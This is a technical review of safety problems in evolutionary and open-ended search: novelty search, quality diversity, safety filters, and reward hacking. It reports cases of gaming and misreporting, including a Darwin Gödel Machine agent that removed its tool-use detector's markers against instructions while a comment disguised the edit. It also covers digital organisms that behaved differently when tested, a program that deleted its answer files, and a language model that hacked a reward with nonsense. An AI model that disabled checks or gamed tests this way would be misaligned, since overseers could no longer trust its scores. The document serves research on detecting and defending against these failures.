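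Arguments about the route that SGD takes apply less well to ES. For example, gradient descent might leave a dormant mechanism alone if it has no effect on the loss. That holds in the simple model of Hoy and colleagues, where gradient descent doesn't move at all in flat directions. ES keeps moving in them, so drift might gradually scramble a dormant harmful behaviour, but it might also scramble refusals that the reward ignores. Relying on drift to remove harmful behaviour would be unwise, since the experiments with language models suggest that many abilities survive a good deal of it.

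The simplicity argument doesn't establish how often SGD or random drawing would produce a deceptive model. Mingard and colleagues' experiments, which found a close match between the two methods, count networks as the same function if they agree on every test example. An honest model and a deceptive one could therefore count as the same function but behave differently in situations the test left out. The smaller differences between optimisers could also matter for safety, which may depend on rare behaviour that hardly affects average accuracy.

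When evolution also chooses the architecture or writes the program, the map from genomes to behaviors changes. A developer who switches from evolving network weights to evolving Python code changes which solutions are common, so results about the simplicity of neural networks no longer apply without new evidence.

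## Specifying what is wanted when the search has no fixed objective

The language models in the previous section learned from a written reward, such as credit for a correct answer. Novelty search has no such reward for the run as a whole, so a designer who wants useful and safe results has to specify them in some other way. Ecoffet and colleagues analyse the problem on three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get, which normally includes that nobody comes to harm. The explicit incentives are the pressures the program applies when it chooses which candidates to keep. The agent incentives are the goals that a resulting agent pursues, if it can learn.

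### Why the incentives are a guess

Someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. That reward may have flaws, and selection tends to favor classifiers that exploit them, but the designer can compare the reward with the goal because both concern accuracy.

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the explicit incentive in open-ended search is often "a speculative hypothesis" about what will prove creative. Their example is a researcher who hopes to obtain general intelligence by imitating biological evolution. The program lets organisms survive and reproduce if they can, with no explicit reward for intelligence. The researcher is betting that competition will eventually make intelligence useful, as it did on Earth. If the result is intelligent but dangerous, the rule has no faulty term for the researcher to correct. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the researcher to an economic regulator,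 who sets the rules of a market but doesn't design the products.

People accept such an indirect rule because a direct one may not work. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer tries to pull both fingers out. The wearer has to push the fingers together first to escape, and a program that rewarded only pulling them apart would never discover this. Lehman and Stanley call a goal deceptive if pursuing a higher score leads away from it, and they suspect that ambitious goals are especially likely to be deceptive.

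A designer can partly test whether a search's incentives predict what it will make. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running the search for a while, copying its state, and continuing the copies with different random numbers. If the copies end up with very different products, the designer can predict little from the incentives. People have had mixed results with living things. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to solve one problem did not solve it and damaged the ecosystem.

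### Whether agents should outgrow the search

Ecoffet and colleagues also argue, contrary to most alignment research, that it may be desirable for agents to stop serving the incentives that produced them. Evolution selected humans for reproduction through substitutes such as hunger and sexual desire. Humans later used reason to examine these desires, invented birth control, and pursued justice, art and friendship for their own sake. A society organised purely to maximise reproduction would discard most of this as waste. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans went beyond the incentive that shaped them.

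The standard objection draws on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's capability and its goals are independent. An extremely capable agent could devote itself to making paperclips while understanding that the goal is trivial. If the thesis is right, an agent that abandons the incentives of its search has no particular reason to adopt human values instead. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the thesis has fairly strong philosophical support, and conclude that open-ended search may be fundamentally in tension with safety work that tries to fix an agent's goals from above.

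The human example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a single case and the people who judge it a success have the values it produced. An AI that no longer followed the incentives that shaped it might be just as pleased with its own values, whatever they were. Moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true, would help if it were correct, since capable agents might then reason their way to the same conclusions as humans. Ecoffet and colleagues mention this possibility but note that philosophers dispute moral realism. Even if it were true, an agent could recognise a moral truth and not care about it.

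### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search repeats four steps:

1. The program runs each candidate and records a description of its behaviour. For a maze robot, the description is just the place where it stops.
2. It gives the candidate a novelty score, based on the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and the archive.
3. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the behaviour enters the archive permanently.
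4. The candidates with the highest scores become parents of the next generation.

The novelty score of a behaviour *x* is its average distance from those neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the *i*th nearest behaviour and the sum runs over the *k* nearest.

Suppose robots move along a corridor, *k* is 3, and the archive holds robots that stopped after 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres. If we ignore the rest of the population, a robot that stops at 2.5 metres is 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 metres from its nearest neighbours, so it scores the mean, 0.83. Another robot falls down a staircase at the end of the corridor and stops at 14 metres. Its distances are 4, 11 and 12 metres, so it scores 9 and is much more likely to become a parent. Once this robot is in the archive, a second robot that falls to the same spot scores only 5, because one of its neighbours is now at distance zero. The score depends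 only on these distances, so it doesn't reflect whether falling is bad.

Novelty search can solve a problem without rewarding progress toward the solution. Lehman and Stanley compared it, in a moderately deceptive maze, with evolution that rewarded ending close to the exit. Both methods reached the exit in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while goal-directed evolution needed 56,334. Choosing parents at random succeeded in only 21 of 40 runs.

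### How often novelty search meets unsafe behaviour

In *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* (2019), Doncieux and colleagues argue that novelty search eventually behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, the set of all possible behaviour descriptions. A program can't sample that space directly, because it can only change genomes and the relation between genomes and behaviours is complicated. Novelty search instead approaches uniform sampling by favouring behaviours that are still rare. A dangerous behaviour that only one genome in a million produces would therefore eventually be sampled as often as any other region of the same size.

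If 3% of the behaviour space is unsafe, 50 independent uniform draws are all safe with probability 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so the search has a 78% chance of meeting at least one unsafe behaviour. Avoiding repetition raises this chance. If the space consists of 100 cells, three of them unsafe, a search that visits 50 different cells has an 88% chance of entering an unsafe one. Even if only one behaviour in 10,000 were unsafe, a long run would probably meet one. The average run in Lehman and Stanley's maze was 18,274 evaluations long, and that many uniform draws would include an unsafe behaviour with probability 84%.

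Real runs depart from this calculation, especially early on. *BR-NS* (2021), which proposes a version of novelty search without an archive, describes ordinary novelty search as expanding its coverage through the behaviour space. The search would then find a hazard far from the starting behaviour only late in the run, so a short run without accidents is weak evidence that a longer one would be safe.

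The search may also stall. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that novelty search does have an objective, which is for the archive to spread over the space while keeping its members far apart. In his simulations in an unbounded five-dimensional space, the search stopped expanding and mostly filled gaps within 500 generations under all seven population settings. He used a simplified version that measured distances between genomes, so the result may not hold for distances between behaviours. But it does mean that novelty search can't be relied on to reach a wanted region of a large space.

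In the robot experiments of *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), evolution with a fitness function typically explored only a narrow region of the behaviour space, while novelty search explored more evenly. An optimiser settles on unsafe behaviour only where that behaviour scores well, and a penalty can lower the score, but novelty search rewards unsafe behaviour simply for being new.

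This contrast applies more to the candidates a search favours than to those it tries. *The importance of being constrained* (2022) reports that up to 93% of the candidates some highly competitive optimisers generate on complicated test functions are outside the permitted range. A program can usually detect these candidates before running them, because the limits apply to the numbers in the genome, but it often can't detect unsafe behaviour until it happens. This doesn't matter in a sealed simulation, but a physical robot can do damage during evaluation.

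### Choosing what counts as behaviour

The most obvious place to influence a search without an objective is the description of behaviour. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that the diversity novelty search finds depends on the beliefs of whoever wrote that description. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, a robot that smashed its way to a corner and one that drove there carefully would count as identical, so the search would neither reward nor penalise new ways of smashing things.

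Adding damage to the description would be a mistake, because the search would count each level of damage as a separate kind of behaviour and look for examples of all of them.

The same problem affects quality diversity, which looks for a collection of candidates that behave differently and are each good of their kind. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the space of possible behaviours into cells and keeps the fittest candidate found in each. *DEI* (2026) uses this algorithm to evolve "warriors", small programs that fight each other in a simulated computer memory. One of its two hand-chosen behaviour dimensions is the share of memory a warrior touches, used as a measure of how aggressively it explores. The algorithm therefore searches for a good warrior at every level of aggression.

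Quality diversity does have a fitness function, which could include a penalty for harm or a score learned from human preferences. But candidates compete only within their own cell. If every behaviour in a cell is harmful, the penalty selects the least harmful one and the archive keeps it. A designer who doesn't want that cell filled has to remove it.

### Requiring a minimal criterion

A designer can also require each candidate to pass a test before it may reproduce, and then select for novelty among those that pass. In the corridor, the test might be that the robot didn't fall. The falling robot would then have no offspring, but the program would still have to run it to find out that it falls. If no candidate passes at first, the search also can't tell which ones came closest.

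Feasible-infeasible novelty search solves this second problem by also breeding designs that break the constraints. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) uses it to design spaceships under constraints set by the designer. Selection favours novelty in the population of designs that satisfy every constraint, and closeness to the border of what is allowed in a second population of designs that break at least one. Children that cross the border move to the other population, which makes both populations more diverse. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes a version of MAP-Elites that likewise keeps one archive for feasible designs and another for infeasible ones.

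This does no harm when the rule-breakers are drawings. With physical robots, it would mean keeping unsafe controllers and improving them until they barely passed, and the next mutation might make them unsafe again. Novelty search also pushes the passing candidates towards the border of the safe region, because that is where unexplored behaviour lies. In a space with many dimensions, most behaviour is near a border. If the safe region were a ten-dimensional cube, about 65% of its volume would lie within 5% of the cube's width from some face.

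### Filtering the archive

A filter on the archive can stop unsafe candidates from becoming parents later, but it can backfire in novelty search, where the archive also determines what counts as new. If a filter keeps the fall at 14 metres out of the archive, the second robot to fall there scores 9 again instead of 5. The search keeps returning to that region because the archive has no record of the fall. A safer design would count unsafe behaviours when measuring novelty but bar the candidates that produced them from breeding. MAP-Elites avoids this problem because it doesn't score candidates by their distance from the archive.

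In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model invents training tasks and writes them as code. A language model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly different. One reason for this separate check is that language models are often better at evaluating ideas than at producing good ones. A designer could add a check for danger at the same point, but it would depend on how well a model can predict, from a task's description and code, what an agent will learn by practising it.

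Robots need a filter that acts before the evaluation. Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, trained neural networks to predict how a walking robot will move. Their program first tries new controllers in this learned model, then runs on the robot only those that it predicts will end in a safe place. It measures the safety of a state *s* as

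ε(s) = (dist(s, Ω) − β) / (max dist − β)

where Ω is the set of dangerous states, β is a safety margin, and "max dist" is the greatest distance from danger encountered so far. The basic rule is to run a controller only if ε is above zero in the predicted final state. The method needs a map of the dangerous areas, and this rule checks only where a movement ends, so it could approve one that passes through danger on the way.

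Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, tested the method on a four-legged robot. The robot explored within half a metre of the centre of its training area. If it strayed further, the program chose known movements to bring it back, and if it went beyond 75 centimetres, training stopped. They compared four versions, running each four times for up to two hours:

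| Predictive filter | Recovery movements | Average number of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 600 |
| No | Yes | 1,400 |
| Yes | No | About 100 |
| No | No | About 100 |

The version with recovery but no filter ran more evaluations because it spent no time training the model. The filter alone lasted only slightly longer than plain MAP-Elites, so most of the protection came from the robot's ability to walk back. Recovery of this kind can correct a reversible error, such as leaving a circle, but not an irreversible one, such as breaking a vase. The filter also needs data before it can predict anything, so each run began with ten random controllers, and these once took the robot out of bounds.

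### Learning from people what counts as different

Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether models of human preferences, which had worked well in reinforcement learning, could also guide open-ended evolution. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, took up a related idea, known as QDHF, in which people's judgements define the behaviour space. A person sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program then adjusts a learned description *z* of each solution to reduce the loss

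max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is distance and the person has judged solution 2 to be more similar to solution 1. The loss reaches zero once solution 3 is further away than solution 2 by at least the margin *m*. As the search finds better solutions, the program collects new judgements and updates the description.

Ding and colleagues first tested this on a robot arm and a maze robot, where they simulated the judgements by comparing true positions. The table gives the quality-diversity score, which adds up the quality of the best solution in each cell. It counts either every solution the search found or only those left in the final archive.

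| Source of the behaviour description | Arm, all found | Arm, archive | Maze, all found | Maze, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Judgements collected only at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Best of four methods without judgements | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

QDHF searched almost as well as a program that knew the true positions, but it kept much less of what it found. Maze robots reached 51.3% of the possible cells during the search, while the final archive covered only 27.2%. Someone who inspected only the final archive would have missed nearly half of the places the robots reached.

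The method also made images from a text-to-image model more varied. In a blind study, participants preferred QDHF's images in 58.4% of responses and the model's own best-matching images in 31.9%. A model trained on human data provided the judgements during this search. Results on the robot arm depended strongly on how accurately the learned description predicted judgements, so a poor model of human opinion would lead to poor search results. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), which developed a similar method at the same time, reports better results than QDHF but leaves open how to handle people who disagree.

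The main limitation for safety is that people's judgements of similarity don't show which outputs they value. If someone says that a picture of a wound looks different from a picture of a flower, the program learns to produce both. QDHF uses a separate score for quality, which for the images measured only how well they matched the prompt.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Open-ended learning can also be wasted on endless trivial variations, such as rearranging cutlery. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that formulas for novelty or interest always have loopholes that allow this, and that language models have learned from human writing what people find interesting. Its system trains an agent by gradient-based reinforcement learning and uses the language model only to help choose the agent's tasks. The system first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate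 is changing. The language model then picks out the ones worth learning, and the system multiplies the weight of the boring ones by 0.001.

In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 impossible ones. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time:

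| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By changes in success rate | 9 | 55 |
| By changes in success rate and interest | 14 | 82 |

The language model did almost as well as a perfect judge, although the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring. The agent learned roughly 68 boring tasks (right-hand column) even though the program hardly ever chose them, more than it learned when the program made no effort to avoid them. Learning to collect one piece of wood teaches an agent most of what it needs to collect five. This result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to use such a judge for safety, because an agent that never practised a dangerous task could likewise become able to do it by practising related harmless ones.

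A weight of 0.001 is also better suited to boring tasks than to dangerous ones, because a thousand dangerous tasks at that weight would together come up as often as one ordinary task. A safety filter would have to set the weight to zero, and the judge's mistakes would then matter more.

In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented tasks for an agent and wrote the code that decided whether the agent had succeeded. One task was to slice a potato with a knife. The code checked, in order, that the potato was visible, that the knife was visible and that the potato was sliced, but not that the agent had used the knife. Although the run had no fixed objective, each task had its own, with the usual opportunities for reward hacking.

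### Filling some niches and never others

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark to test whether any of these controls work. It builds on an earlier system that used MAP-Elites to evolve images, with a niche for each kind of object. Given lists of wanted and unwanted niches, the search would have to find excellent solutions for the wanted ones without ever discovering a high-scoring solution for an unwanted one. In a simpler version, novelty search would have to find as many new robot controllers as possible without ever evaluating one that hits a wall.

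It is unclear whether anyone has run either version. Smith and colleagues ran a robot experiment close to the simpler one, with a circle in place of the wall, but they let the robot cross the inner boundary and then recover. Lim and colleagues used obstacles and stricter safety rules, and found that having many different movements available was important for staying safe, so diversity may help with control as well as make it harder.

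The word "ever" makes the benchmark very hard to meet. Suppose that 3% of candidates are unsafe and that a filter catches 99% of those before they run. If the search generates 18,274 candidates, as in an average run of Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment, five or six unsafe ones will get through on average. To keep the chance of any getting through below 5%, the filter could miss no more than about one unsafe candidate in 10,000.

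## How selection exploits flaws in a fitness measure

The estimate of how many unsafe candidates get past a filter was calculated as if misses were independent. In an evolutionary run they are connected, because a candidate that slips through can become a parent, and its offspring inherit whatever got it through. Traits that exploit a flawed fitness function can spread in the same way. Reward hacking can therefore occur without gradients if the measure has a flaw, candidates benefit from it to different degrees, and the program copies the ones with the best scores.

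### Creatures that fell instead of walking

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, and the neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to travel across the ground, so he defined fitness as average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to get further.

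Tall creatures could score well by falling over. When an upright pole 20 metres tall tips over, its centre moves 10 metres sideways, an average of 1 metre per second over a 10-second trial. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Every mutation that adds height therefore raises fitness, whereas a leg is of little use until the creature can coordinate it. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to collapse before the measurement began.

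A patch can also open a new loophole. Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some evolved into a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. These scored almost ten times as high as the earlier jumpers.

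Selection also exploits flaws in software tests. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution, scoring each candidate by how many tests it passes. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers. The test gave full marks when those files were missing, so all the other candidates scored perfectly too.

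Lehman and his co-authors chose these stories from 90 submissions. The collection shows that reward hacking happens without gradients, but it can't show how often.

### Organisms that behaved differently in the test

The most important case for safety testing comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without faster copying confusing the result. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. This should have prevented copying rates from rising, but they stayed level for a while and then began to climb.

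Ofria discovered that he had used the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs and to copy themselves quickly the rest of the time.

No organism had to know that a test was under way. Mutations change how organisms respond to inputs, and Ofria's system treated the resulting mutants differently:

- A mutant that copied faster on all inputs failed the test, and the system deleted it.
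- A mutant that copied at its parent's rate passed but gained no advantage.
- A mutant that happened to stall on the test inputs, and copied faster on others, passed and then left more descendants than its neighbours.

Mutants of the last kind can be very rare at first. But if one has 10% more offspring per generation than the others, its descendants will grow from one for every 10,000 ordinary organisms to an equal number in about 97 generations. Later mutations that refine the response can spread in the same way. The test created this advantage, since stalling on particular inputs would otherwise have been useless.

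Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator. The behaviour resembles deceptive alignment, although these organisms had no goals and no concept of a test. Selection can make systems behave differently when they are being tested, even if they are far too simple to plan to do so. Showing that a system has no wish or ability to deceive therefore does not rule out such a difference.

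Ofria's first fix was to draw the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing, and because the system tested only new mutants, a single pass could protect a lineage until its next mutation. Ten tests in a row would have cut that chance to about one in 1,000. But an organism that performed the tasks only a tenth of the time would still have had a 35% chance of passing all ten, so stricter testing could have favoured organisms that performed the tasks less often, instead of eliminating the behaviour.

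The fix that worked was to track copying rates along each lineage as the organisms lived, and to eliminate any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors. The organisms then had no separate test to respond to. Ofria's organisms had no explicit fitness function, only the ability to copy themselves and a test to pass. A search without an objective can still be exploited in this way if a flawed filter remains.

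### How far one round of selection goes

To find out how much exploitation a method produces, researchers need to know the true quality of its results as well as the measured score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) created an artificial setting where they could compare the two. They used reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers people would prefer. A large "gold" reward model took the place of people, so its score served as the true quality, and they trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised a language model to score well on one of the smaller models and tracked its gold score.

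They compared two methods. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one that scores highest, which is selection without inheritance. The other method was reinforcement learning. Under both, the gold score rose at first and later fell, following different curves:

best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The constants α and β differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly exploitation reduces it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation.

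For best-of-*n*, the distance d depends only on *n*. Suppose we rank all possible answers by score and let *u* be the share of answers that a given answer beats. The original model's answers are spread evenly between *u* = 0 and *u* = 1, while the best of *n* has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winning answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For *n* = 1,000 this is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909, so d is about 2.4.

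| Answers generated (*n*) | KL divergence | d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed it at *n* = 60,000. This 60-fold increase in *n* raises d by only 30%.

Best-of-*n* is a weak stand-in for evolution because every answer comes from the same unchanged model. Selection can therefore raise the probability of a particular answer by a factor of at most *n*. If the model would produce an exploit once in a million attempts, the chance of seeing it among 1,000 answers is about 0.1%.

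Evolutionary search breeds each generation from the best candidates of the last, so it can assemble an exploit in stages. Suppose an exploit requires three changes, each of which appears in one offspring in 100 and raises the score by itself. Finding all three at once would take about a million candidates. A search that breeds 100 offspring per generation and keeps the best would need about four generations on average, or roughly 400 candidates, because the changes can arrive in any order. This advantage disappears if the changes raise the score only when all three are present.

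The reinforcement learning curve can't simply be applied to evolution either. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning diverged much further from the initial model than best-of-*n* did for the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either the gold score or the score being optimised, while some small, well-aimed changes alter its behaviour a great deal. Random drift in evolution strategies (ES) could produce many changes that only increase the divergence. Reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the score being optimised, so it is better to compare methods at equal values of the optimised score.

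### Later comparisons

Researchers have since extended these curves, but not to evolving populations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preference data without training a separate reward model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of data, and finds that true performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human-style comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes log M, further optimisation brings little benefit. Increasing M from 1,000 to a million raises the maximum performance by only about 40%. The law held both for best-of-*n* and for a method that shifts a model's probabilities towards better-scoring answers.

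Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared several methods, including reinforcement learning, best-of-*n*, and an evolutionary search that used a language model for mutation and recombination. They gave each method the same reward and the same number of attempts in simulated regulatory settings, some of which had known loopholes. Best-of-*n* and the evolutionary search each found a little over half of the known loopholes, while reinforcement learning found about three-fifths. This suggests that search without gradients can find many of the same flaws, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a gradient because only reinforcement learning changed the model's weights.

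### An experiment in which ES did not hack

Qiu and colleagues report a more favourable result for evolution when it changes the weights themselves. They trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give concise answers, using ES and the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

with length counted in characters. This formula doesn't check whether the answer is correct or even meaningful. There were only two training questions, whose shortest correct answers were "8" and "No", so almost any reply of one or two characters would score well.

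Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times for 1,000 steps, with 30 replies per question at every step. They then tested the models on eight other questions, sampling 20 replies to each. GRPO could include a penalty on KL divergence from the original model's output probabilities, but ES had none. The formula can't give a positive reward, so the scores below must come from a rescaled version, where higher is better.

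| Method and setting | Reward (mean ± SD) | KL divergence (mean ± SD) | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
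| ES, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

When GRPO hacked the reward, the model gave short replies of nonsensical symbols. The averages in the first two rows exclude the models that did this, which may explain why GRPO appears to have moved less without a penalty than with one. The noisier ES setting achieved the highest average reward in the table, so ES didn't avoid hacking merely by optimising less.

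Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation based on where each method introduces randomness. GRPO picks each token, or piece of text, at random according to the model's probabilities, so it sometimes picks a meaningless symbol. If that symbol scores well, GRPO makes it more likely. ES instead randomly perturbs the model's weights, and each perturbed copy always picks its most probable token.

ES also maximises the average reward of many perturbed copies, so a hack has to keep working when the weights change slightly. Suppose an honest solution earns 0.9 in every copy, while a hack earns 1 in the copies where it works and 0 in the rest. The hack gives a higher average only if it works in more than 90% of the copies.

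This mechanism would protect against fragile hacks but not sturdy ones. Sims's tall creatures would probably still have scored well, since a slightly different tall body still falls over. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for their broader hypothesis that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward landscape.

The experiment covers one task and one model, with four runs per setting. Even if we pool the eight ES runs in the table, a method that hacked in 31% of runs would have about a 5% chance of showing no hacking in all eight. The paper has since appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the conciseness experiment.

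Other evidence suggests that the low KL divergence, at least, doesn't generalise. When Abdi and colleagues trained a model with ES on arithmetic problems, its divergence from the original model kept growing. Divergence didn't grow consistently under GRPO, which they attribute to GRPO's explicit KL penalty. Their task rewarded correct arithmetic, which nonsense can't provide, so it doesn't test whether ES is less prone to hacking.

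### The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains

Selection can exploit flaws in a fitness measure in different ways when it acts on code instead of weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues evolves the Python code around a frozen language model. Each new agent first attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more on the SWE-bench test, and the strongest agents go on to another 140.

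Every agent in the archive, even a poor one, keeps some chance of becoming a parent. This allowed the search to get through temporary setbacks, such as two versions in the best agent's lineage that scored worse than their parents. Zhang and colleagues also tested two variants, one that always built on the latest working agent and one in which the original agent made all the modifications. Both did worse than the full system. The agents can edit their own code, but not the program that chooses parents and maintains the archive.

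On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used during the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller.

No agent has to cheat for this to happen. When a search picks the best of many noisy scores, it partly picks good luck. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which the measured score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise that averages zero. A candidate's expected true advantage is then its measured advantage multiplied by

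Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise vary equally, half of a winner's apparent advantage is luck. The evolved agent may also have adapted to the tasks used for selection, which would likewise lower its score on the full benchmark.

Most of the improvement still seems genuine. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the score of the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from a starting score of 20.0%. The evolved code also improved results with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% for the original agent to 59.5% for the evolved one.

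### The agent that disabled its detector

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the underlying language model. In long sessions, the model sometimes reported using a tool it had not used, and even invented the tool's output. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever the model used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted this as imitated tool use.

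One agent achieved the maximum score of 2.0 with only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector could not find the fault, which was still there. Another agent reduced the fault by legitimate means and scored 1.67, so ranking the agents by score would have favored the one that disabled the detector.

A comment in the altered code describes the edit as a switch to a more structured log format. The language model's edit may have been an attempt to defeat the detector or just tidying up, but selection would favour it either way, just as it favoured Ofria's organisms. Ofria's variation came from random mutations, whereas a language model can read its instructions and past results and propose a working exploit in one step.

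### How exploits spread among evolved programs

Similar failures are now common in systems that use language models to mutate programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. Reward hacks were a frequent problem, even though an AI critic checked each experiment for common loopholes before the search began. One user described a program that had changed what "length" meant for a list.

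An exploit can take over a population. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), three of the five scoring programs accepted solutions that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a scheduling problem, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all contained the same exploit. A developer who looked at several top candidates to check that the best one wasn't a fluke would have found that they appeared to agree.

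The search may also discard good solutions it has already found. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for better programs for deciding what a language model keeps in its working memory. The scoring program did not enforce a rule about the output, which led to two different hacks. In one run, the search found a legitimate program at step 1,073 but later discarded it, and a program that exploited the missing check took the top score at step 1,264. The researchers threw out the later program and reported the earlier one.

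### Defences that suit any kind of search

Held-out tests only need a system's outputs, so they work regardless of how a developer made it. They revealed that the Polyglot gain was inflated, but also that much of it was real. However, new tests don't help if they have the same flaw as the old ones. GenProg's empty list would pass any new sorting test that only checked the order of the output. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* describes a recent example, in which a simulator used figures supplied by the candidate to calculate the cost of sending data. Running the simulator again reproduced the same false cost, and only a comparison with the real network exposed it.

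Hiding the checking code helps when a language model writes the mutations, because the model then has less information about the check. Zhang and colleagues hid the code that detected false tool use, and report that hacking was more frequent when agents could see it. The hack still occurred with the code hidden, because selection can favour a change that happens to fool the check. Hiding the code gives no protection when mutations are random, because they don't depend on the checking code.

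A developer can also remove detected hacks from the breeding population. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) does this with a second AI agent that inspects each candidate's code after the ordinary evaluation. This can stop one inflated score from dominating the choice of parents, but it also makes the inspector part of the fitness test. If the inspector misses one type of exploit, candidates that use it will survive and multiply. An additional check that never affects breeding would measure the final result more reliably.

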